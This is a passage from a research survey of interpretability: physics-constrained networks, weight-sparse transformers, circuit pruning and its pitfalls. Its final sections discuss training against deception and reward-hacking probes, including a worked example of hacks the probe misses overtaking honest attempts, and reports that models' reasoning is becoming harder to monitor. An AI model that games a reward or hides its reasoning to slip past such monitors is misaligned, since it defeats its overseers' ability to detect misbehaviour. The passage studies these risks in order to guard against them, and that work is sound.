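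The researchers also tracked the model during training. For roughly the first 20 passes through the data, its predicted forces barely changed when the atoms rotated. Then the forces quite suddenly began to rotate with the atoms. The same method can separate any layer's activations into a part that stays the same under rotation, a part that rotates like an arrow, and more complicated parts. This shows how the layer responds to rotation, but not what any of its variables stands for.

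Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a very small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. When they trained it on shapes in shifted positions, its attention concentrated on a single point of each shape, and the next step tended to subtract that point's position from the others. In effect, the network measured positions relative to a landmark, much as an engineer might have designed it to. When they trained it on rotated shapes, its attention patterns hardly changed as a shape turned.

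Nobody had trained this network to be legible, so the result gives some support to interpreting ordinary models after training. But the researchers knew which symmetry to look for and had a list of mechanisms from earlier theory. They also haven't yet tested the proposed mechanisms by intervening on them in the full network. The mechanisms explain why the answer stays the same when a chair moves, but not how the network recognises a chair.

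### Why lawful outputs don't make a model readable

An equivariant network that derives its forces from an energy conserves energy exactly, and its forces rotate correctly with the atoms, even when its weights are random. Before training, its predictions are worthless and its internal variables don't stand for anything. A model's obedience to these laws is therefore not evidence that anyone can read its internals.

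Built-in laws help an overseer by ruling out a class of failures on every input, including untested ones, as long as the software calculates accurately enough. If a model is built to conserve energy, an engineer simulating a new battery material doesn't have to worry that energy will appear from nowhere. But if she asks why the model predicts that the material is stable, the law won't help her much. She can read the total energy, and usually each atom's share of it, but not the millions of calculations that produced those numbers.

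### An accurate model without a law of gravity

A network can also predict lawful behaviour very accurately without learning the law in a usable form. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a gravitational force, and his law also applied to problems other than orbits.

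Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, leaving out the small pulls between planets. They recorded each one as a sequence of positions of the sun and planets, at intervals of either a week or six months. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it hadn't trained on, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

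In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved. If the network had organised what it learned around these quantities, they should shape how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answers were simple functions of these quantities, and fine-tuned the network on each. It often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones. They call this test an inductive bias probe, but it examines only the network's behaviour, whereas an ordinary probe examines its activations.

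The researchers then asked for the force itself. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this separately for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two masses and $r$ for the distance, four of the results were:

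| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The formula for the remaining galaxy was just as strange. Three of the five formulas don't include distance. For comparison, the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law from it every time.

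Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five formulas should not be read as five laws of gravity inside the network. If the predictions follow no simple law, the formula will fit badly and change from one sample to the next. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the network received only positions. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass when the sun is far heavier, so the network had almost no way of finding that mass. Even while ignoring the masses, it could have learned that the force weakens with the square of the distance, since the distance can be calculated from the positions, but it did not.

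Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation by studying networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, but they allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. The networks seem to have kept only the information about the board that they needed to predict a legal move. In the same way, predicting orbits may not require a concept of force.

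### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer failed because of how the researchers had set up the task, and that three fairly general changes make forces appear in the model.

Liu and colleagues' first change was to give their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Each of the 7,000 bins had started with its own random list of numbers, so the network had no initial information about which bins were close together in space. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network that Vafa's group had released, they could recover a bin's coordinate only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and it would be hard to calculate a force from such blurred distances.

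This made the buildup of prediction errors worse. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of its next input, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

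Given the last 100 positions, the model still didn't represent forces precisely, but represented each orbit as an ellipse. Probes recovered the ellipse's size, shape and orientation almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

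The mathematics of motion suggests why two positions have this effect. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r(t + \Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t - \Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network otherwise needs only the acceleration $a(t)$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, the network can fit a curve and extend it, but with two it has to work out something equivalent to the force.

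The network with forces was less accurate. Longer inputs gave better predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data, which could justify the lower accuracy.

Their simulations were also simpler than those in the original experiment. Each had one planet and a fixed sun that always had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. We don't know whether the same changes would work when masses vary. And the evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force to make predictions.

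The ellipses also matter for oversight. Kepler's description is readable, and people used it for decades before Newton, but an auditor who tested this network only for Newton's force might conclude that it had learned nothing a person could understand.

### When nobody knows the equations

Atoms and planets are unusually favourable cases. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) point out in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that models of atoms approximate equations that physicists know completely, whereas machine learning usually deals with data whose laws are unknown or don't exist.

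Some constraints require less knowledge than others. Penalizing a model's predictions for violating an equation requires knowing the whole equation. A symmetry can be known even when the equation isn't. For example, rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, regardless of which equations govern its folding. But a wrong constraint makes predictions worse. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, so a model that had to conserve the pendulum's energy would predict that it swings forever.

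The restriction to two past positions also depends on physics, even though it looks general. It works because a planet's position and velocity determine its future. A language model that could use only the last two words would be nearly useless, and nobody knows how much of a patient's history a model needs to predict the course of a disease. A developer who has to guess may choose too short a history, which leaves out information the model needs, or too long a history, which may lead the model to fit a curve instead of learning the mechanism.

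A more promising approach is to build in the relationships people are sure of and leave only small parts for the model to learn. In 2023 work cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbital data and recovered the law of gravity. With the laws of motion fixed, the network essentially had to learn only the force between two bodies, which is simple enough to write as a formula. Engineers could do something similar for a chemical plant, where they know that mass is conserved and how the tanks connect but not how fast each reaction runs. Each learned part would then have a known meaning and few inputs, so a person could plot it and check it.

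Nobody has a comparable framework for the open-ended tasks people give language models. No conserved quantity changes when a model deceives someone. The nearest equivalents are consistency rules, such as requiring that the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation add up to one. A developer can impose such a rule through a penalty or the form of the output, but a model that is consistently wrong or dishonest would satisfy it just as well.

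## Training sparse networks and checking their circuits

Concept labels and physical laws require someone to know in advance what a model should represent. Other methods only require the model to be simple in some measurable way, and people work out afterwards what its parts mean.

Wu and colleagues introduced an early example, tree regularization, in 2018. During training, it fits a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to the network's outputs and penalises the network when the tree takes many questions to reach an answer. A doctor can then read a short tree that mostly agrees with the network. But the tree is still a separate model that imitates the network, so Rudin's objection applies to it.

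Softmax linear units, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replace the function each neuron applies with one that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. With this change, more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, and the models performed about as well as before. But the suppression is only partial, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that it can hide a neuron's unrelated meanings without removing them.

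### How OpenAI trains a sparse transformer

OpenAI's sparse training restricts the connections between neurons instead. Each neuron then has too few connections for the network to spread one concept across thousands of places.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary transformer on Python code. Each training step updates every weight, then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, keeping half would leave only 0.9 and −0.5. The next step updates every weight again, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero if the update makes it large enough to keep.

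The share of weights kept falls steadily from 100% over the first half of training, to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each point, because some activation sparsity also made the circuits smaller.

This is a hard rule, so the developer chooses exactly how many nonzero weights the model has. In a small test, a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights gave slightly worse predictions than this rule did at every level of sparsity.

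Making a model sparser at a fixed size lowers its capability, but the developer can also make the model wider without adding nonzero weights, which spreads the same number of connections over more neurons. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model this way made its predictions better and its circuits simpler.

### From a network to a circuit

Even a sparse network has too many connections to read at once, so the researchers studied one task at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because `.add` should follow a set and `+=` a string. In another, it has to choose whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name.

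For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node a switch, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. Turning a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, which is called mean ablation. An algorithm then looked for the switch settings that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + k \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

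where $k$ sets how strongly it favours small circuits. The researchers usually accepted a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

They did the same with a dense model, meaning an ordinary one with nearly all its weights in use, that predicted code about as well. Matching the models' ability matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the model did very badly on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

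A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers spent about a day studying each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. The one that closes a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, few enough that the researchers think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

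### The circuit that counts brackets

A more revealing task is closing a Python list. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a list inside another list may need two. The model does this with attention heads, which let each position in the text collect a weighted average of information from earlier positions. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one and gives better matches more weight.

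The circuit works in three steps. First, the model marks every opening bracket with a signal. Next, an attention head averages that signal over the text so far. The head's query is almost zero, so it gives every position about the same weight, and its output is roughly

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $b_t$ is high for an opening bracket and low otherwise. The model uses $d$ as its measure of how deeply the list is nested. Finally, a second head compares $d$ with a threshold and promotes the double closing bracket only if $d$ is high enough.

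The weakness is that $d$ is an average, not a count. Suppose $b_t$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for everything else, and the threshold is 0.08. After 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model closes both flat and nested lists correctly. But after 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one.

The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal, as expected from the circuit. The researchers also predicted that extra opening brackets earlier in the text would raise the average. When they put some in a code comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

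This is the best evidence so far that sparse training can help an overseer. Researchers read the circuit and correctly predicted that the model would fail on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit. The circuit gave them a reason to try long lists, though a tester who happened to try them would have found the same failure.

The circuit was also harder to isolate than this description suggests. The researchers removed a layer that seemed redundant and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate. The six main numbers in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without starting from the task.

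### What sparse wiring costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from hardware that multiplies large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, that hardware does about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Sparse weights are scattered irregularly, so the faster hardware would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues think better software would help but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

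The other limit is size, as the researchers couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Leo Gao wrote in 2025 that developers will probably never train the most capable models this way. The aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that researchers could study to learn what to look for in stronger ones.

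Limiting how many neurons are active at once may take less compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained small transformers on children's stories and kept only the $K$ most active neurons in each layer for each token (8 out of 8,192 in their main model). They had a language model describe what activates a neuron and use the description to pick out new text that would activate it. The language model was right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

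The sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as that dense model. According to a formula fitted to 35 models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This is far less than a hundredfold increase in compute, but the models had only five layers, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models. Limiting the number of active neurons also leaves each neuron with all its connections.

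Sparse wiring doesn't always make a network's parts easier to understand. In a comparison of image networks, the sparse ones had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer edges, but their neurons were no more selective and no easier to interpret.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

The usual test of a circuit is whether it can do the task by itself. Arora and colleagues measure this with a score called faithfulness:

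$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 10, the circuit 9.6 and the fully ablated model 2, faithfulness is 0.95. This score compares only outputs, so a circuit could score 1 but reach the answer differently from the full model.

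In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated OpenAI's experiments and showed that this happens. The researcher trained new models on simple stories and tested them on three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. On two of the tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

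The researcher then changed the pronoun task into a nonsense one, where the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A language model has no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. Pruning had apparently created a behaviour that the full model didn't have, though the circuit used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

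A network contains thousands of nodes that push its output in different directions, so a search that can switch off any of them may find a few whose combined effect happens to give the desired answer. OpenAI's procedure runs pruning 256 times for each model and task to find the best settings, and it also rescales the pruned model's output scores.

Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head focused on the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the sentence in the pruned one. Anyone who studied only the pruned circuit would have described these parts of the full model wrongly.

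The last test checked whether circuits generalise as the full model does. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named, "him". The researcher pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the gender of the second name and outputting the opposite pronoun. That shortcut always gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender.

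The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they matched, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well enough on the original sentences, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, so a researcher who ran the procedure once could easily have found the wrong mechanism.

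The researcher concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also turned nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but perhaps less faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun task would have taken about 100 nodes.

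These findings cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure than on the bracket circuit. The figure depends only on circuit size and task loss, and a misleading circuit can do well on both. The bracket circuit correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were an artifact of pruning.

### Harder tests for a circuit

The pronoun example suggests testing a circuit on inputs where a shortcut and the real mechanism would give different answers. The circuit should give the same answers as the full model on these inputs, even when the full model is wrong. But someone has to think of the shortcut before they can choose the inputs, and the most worrying shortcuts may be ones nobody has thought of.

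Another remedy addresses a distortion caused by normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a standard size. Suppose the activations entering this step have size 10, and the circuit's nodes contribute 1 towards the right answer. Rescaling to size 1 reduces that contribution to 0.1. If pruning has already shrunk the activations to size 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5, so the circuit looks five times as powerful as it is in the full model.

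To prevent this, researchers can record the scaling factors from the full model and use them in the pruned one. In the February replication, freezing the factors made circuits much larger at the same task loss. The larger model's pronoun circuits generalised better as a result, but the smaller model's generalised worse, so freezing isn't a complete solution.

A third problem is that ablating everything outside the circuit at once can hide parts that matter. Suppose one part adds 4 to a word's score and another subtracts 4. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the standard test counts both as irrelevant, even though ablating either alone would change the score by 4. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter test, which requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly irrelevant parts is ablated,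 fully or partly.

Nobody can test every combination of parts, since even 100 parts have $2^{100}$ combinations. Researchers can try combinations at random or use adversarial ablation, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging one. Bushnaq and colleagues used both in the training step of a method that splits an ordinary language model's weights into simple parts. Their model had 67 million parameters, and the method split it into about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token.

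When the researchers partly ablated the other parts at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after only 27% of its training. Adversarial ablation did much more harm. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

| Steps of searching for a damaging ablation | Divergence from the original model |
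|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |

Bushnaq and colleagues call the result somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, because a strong enough search could combine many tiny accidental effects and break even a correct explanation. But there is no agreed number of steps that a good explanation should survive, so developers who report this test need to say how hard they searched.

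Gao and colleagues discuss another strict test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs. If a node supposedly detects only whether a variable is a string, its value for one string should work just as well for any other. The circuit should also still work when nodes outside it are given any value they take in ordinary text, not just their average. They say their circuits don't fully pass, and that even the requirement for nodes outside the circuit was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

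Beating chance is a weaker standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and the circuits do better every time. But the nonsense circuit would probably beat random sets too, because the algorithm searched for connections that worked. A better control is to run the same search on a task the model can't do and see how well the result scores.

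A circuit can score well without being the only explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong circuit non-uniqueness, in which two circuits with few connections in common both pass the same faithfulness test. A developer can check for this by pruning several times from different starting points. If the resulting circuits include different parts, nobody should treat one of them as the explanation.

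### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what each weight does in the full model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

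To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, that removes 90% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.08, that removes 20%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. It also can't apply to more than half the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

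The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
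| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is much clearer on new text, where nearly all the dense models' rules failed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and the evidence doesn't depend on the pruning method. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had reliable rules.

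These rules can also be more precise than a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activity might miss that distinction.

But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules can't express, since the rules mostly refer to the current word and its neighbours. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They were tested on new text from the same source as the old, so the test doesn't show whether they would hold in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer would most need them.

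### Making a finished model sparser

Training from scratch is the most expensive part of OpenAI's approach. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and reduce only the links between positions in the text. Each attention head gets a gate for every pair of positions. The gate opens at random with probability

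$$\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $q_i$ is the query from one position, $k_j$ is the key from another, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A closed gate lets nothing through. Ordinary attention, by contrast, gives even irrelevant positions a small weight.

Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss on text below a limit. The algorithm gives more weight to prediction when the loss is above the limit and more to closing gates when it is below. The developer therefore decides how much performance to give up and doesn't have to guess what penalty on open gates would produce that result.

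Sparse training raised each model's loss only slightly. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. After this training, circuits for several standard tasks needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Explaining how GPT-2 copies a letter from earlier in a sequence took 61 heads before the training and 9 after it.

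This method works on much larger models than sparse weights do, but it makes less of each model readable. It shows which positions exchange information, but the neurons that process that information keep all their connections. The further training may also change how the model does a task. That is fine if the developer deploys the sparse version, but a circuit found in the sparse version may not explain the original well.

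*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes an algorithm that concentrates a single behaviour in a smaller circuit. In each round, it removes the least important connections and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining ones. It undoes the round if accuracy on the task falls by more than five percentage points or if the model becomes more than 5% worse at predicting other text, as measured by perplexity. Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from a leading method that does not change the weights, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 cases.

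Very small circuits make some of the stricter tests possible. A computer can try all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but it can't try all $2^{400}$ subsets of one with 400. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 small circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that worked, while the other eight contained unnecessary connections.

The add-on may have changed how the model does the task, so Senthil Kumar also compared the circuits with the original model. In 10 of 11 cases, these circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size taken directly from it. This result is more useful than the reduction in size. But the method starts from a chosen behaviour, so it can't reveal one that nobody suspected.

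### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with bridges, small learned functions that translate activations from one model to the other. They placed a bridge before each attention step and each layer of neurons.

Training penalises a bridge when its translation doesn't match the other model's activations. It also uses hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the other model runs the remaining layers. The hybrids are trained to match the dense model's predictions. This is meant to make the sparse model follow the dense model's computation layer by layer, since a sparse model that matched only the final answers could compute them differently.

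The researchers tested two interventions. In the first, they found the part of the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They changed the recorded mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction moved in the right direction, but less sharply.

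These results show that the bridges can find changes that affect the dense model as intended, but not that the dense model normally computes its answer the way the sparse one does. Adding a suitable direction to a model's activations can change its output even if the model rarely uses that direction. The circuit tests described earlier, such as predicting new failures and then finding them in the dense model, would be more convincing.

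To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. An overseer could then study how a capable dense model handles those cases without making the whole model sparse. The sparse model would have to be good enough to follow the dense one on such text. So far, Gao and colleagues have bridged only small four-layer models, on tasks as simple as choosing a quotation mark.

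## Using readings of the internals as a training signal

Gao and colleagues want to train sparse models alongside capable ones and read the sparse models to study how the capable ones handle deception. A developer with a reliable reading of deception might also train the capable model until the reading no longer shows deception. Researchers disagree about whether that would make the model honest or only make the reading unreliable.

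### Pressure on form and pressure on content

Training can put two kinds of pressure on a model's internals. Pressure on form rewards the model for being readable, whatever the reading is. Pressure on content rewards it for a particular reading, such as "no deception detected". If $h$ stands for the activations and $d(h)$ for a detector's score, a developer who applied both would minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{legibility}} + \mu\, d(h)$$

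where $\lambda$ sets the pressure on form and $\mu$ the pressure on content.

The knee grader's training constrains the form of its representations. Its bone spur variable has to match the radiologists' findings, so training penalises the model for missing a spur as well as for reporting one that isn't there. If a hospital wanted fewer severe grades and penalised every high value of that variable, the variable would stop tracking bone spurs, because training can change the variable but not the patients' knees.

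If a developer penalises a model during training for scoring high on a lie detector, the score may fall because the model lies less or because the detector misses more of its lies.

Sparse training puts pressure only on the form of a model's computation. A limit on the number of nonzero weights applies equally to a circuit for deceiving people and a circuit for closing brackets. Concept bottlenecks also put pressure only on form, as long as their labels accurately describe the input.

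A LessWrong post about Guide Labs' Steerling-8B disputes this. It calls the loss that matches the model's concepts to labels an obvious example of "the most forbidden technique", which means training an AI on the tools people use to inspect it. But if a passage is about fraud, that loss penalises a low "fraud" value, so it doesn't reward the model for hiding the concept. The post also raises the concern that the concepts might not affect the model's decisions. This is a sound objection to pressure on form, which rewards readable variables whether or not the model uses them.

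Pressure on form can also become pressure on content even if the concept loss doesn't change. Suppose people rated Steerling-8B's answers while looking at a list of the concepts behind each one, and Guide Labs trained the model on the ratings. People would probably mark down an answer with "deception" near the top of the list, so training would reward the model for keeping that concept low. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the most reassuring concepts applies the same pressure more weakly.

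### The most forbidden technique

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the standard argument against putting training pressure on the content of a model's thoughts. He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

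In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stated the objection to this kind of training as a rule. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the rule and endorses it for language models. If an AI produces an output $X$ by some method $M$, and people study $M$ with a technique $T$, the rule is that developers should train only on $X$ and never on $M$ or $T$, because people use $T$ to find out whether the model is misbehaving. A developer who trains on $T$ loses that warning where it matters most. Experiments have since found that a detector's signal can fade while the behaviour it was built to detect remains.

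Overseers have more to lose here than they did in 2022, because they have to rely more on a model's activations if its written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

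Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the taboo on using model internals in training goes too far. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Training on outputs can also teach a model to seem well behaved when it isn't, but developers do it anyway. Some goals may be much easier to specify using the internals. For example, the internals might show whether a model behaved well only because it had noticed it was being watched.

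A commenter replied that after training on a model's outputs, a developer can still check its written reasoning and then its internals, whereas training on the internals leaves nothing deeper to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and some may keep working when others break.

### How much of the pressure falls on the detector

Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector has both a good and a bad effect, but he doesn't say how large each one is. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that their relative sizes depend heavily on the method.

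The essay's example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times and an accurate probe flags 16 attempts as hacks. Nearly all of the other 16 will be honest. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded attempts more likely, so if the developer subtracts the probe's score from the reward, training will mostly reinforce honest attempts.

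The developer could instead add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. Training would then compute how to change the reading directly, and the reading is usually easier to change than the behaviour. The essay predicts that this version will fail.

The argument about the 32 attempts describes the start of training better than the end. Suppose the model begins with 50% honest attempts, 47.5% hacks that the probe catches, and 2.5% hacks that it misses. Caught hacks earn nothing, missed hacks always earn the full reward, and honest attempts succeed half the time. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its average reward, the ratio of missed hacks to honest attempts doubles every round:

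$$\frac{2.5}{50} \times 2^5 = 1.6$$

After five rounds, missed hacks outnumber honest attempts. If honest attempts earned as much reward as hacks, there would still be only one missed hack for every 20 honest attempts.

Real training is more complicated, but Nanda makes the same point in general terms. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest way for a model to do well. The probe has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way, but if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, defeating the probe only has to be harder than behaving that way.

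Nanda is more worried about developers who regularly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps, to keep up with changes in the model. Retraining would probably make the method more effective, but Nanda suspects that training meant to change what the model represents would eventually make its representations hard for any probe to read. If the developer trains against one fixed probe, a new probe may still work afterwards. Nanda presents these views as intuitions that need testing. A commenter disagreed about retraining, arguing that if the model's representations first shift in a way that a new probe can read, they will probably keep shifting in that way.

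### Separating beliefs from goals

Byrnes accepts the argument against training language models on their internals, but thinks a differently built AI might avoid the problem. The idea is based on how human compassion works. People can feel bad merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside its learned model of the world.

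In a simplified version of the proposal, the AI's beliefs are a list of numbers $b$, and its goals are a list of weights $w$ that score any thought or plan:

$$v = w \cdot b$$

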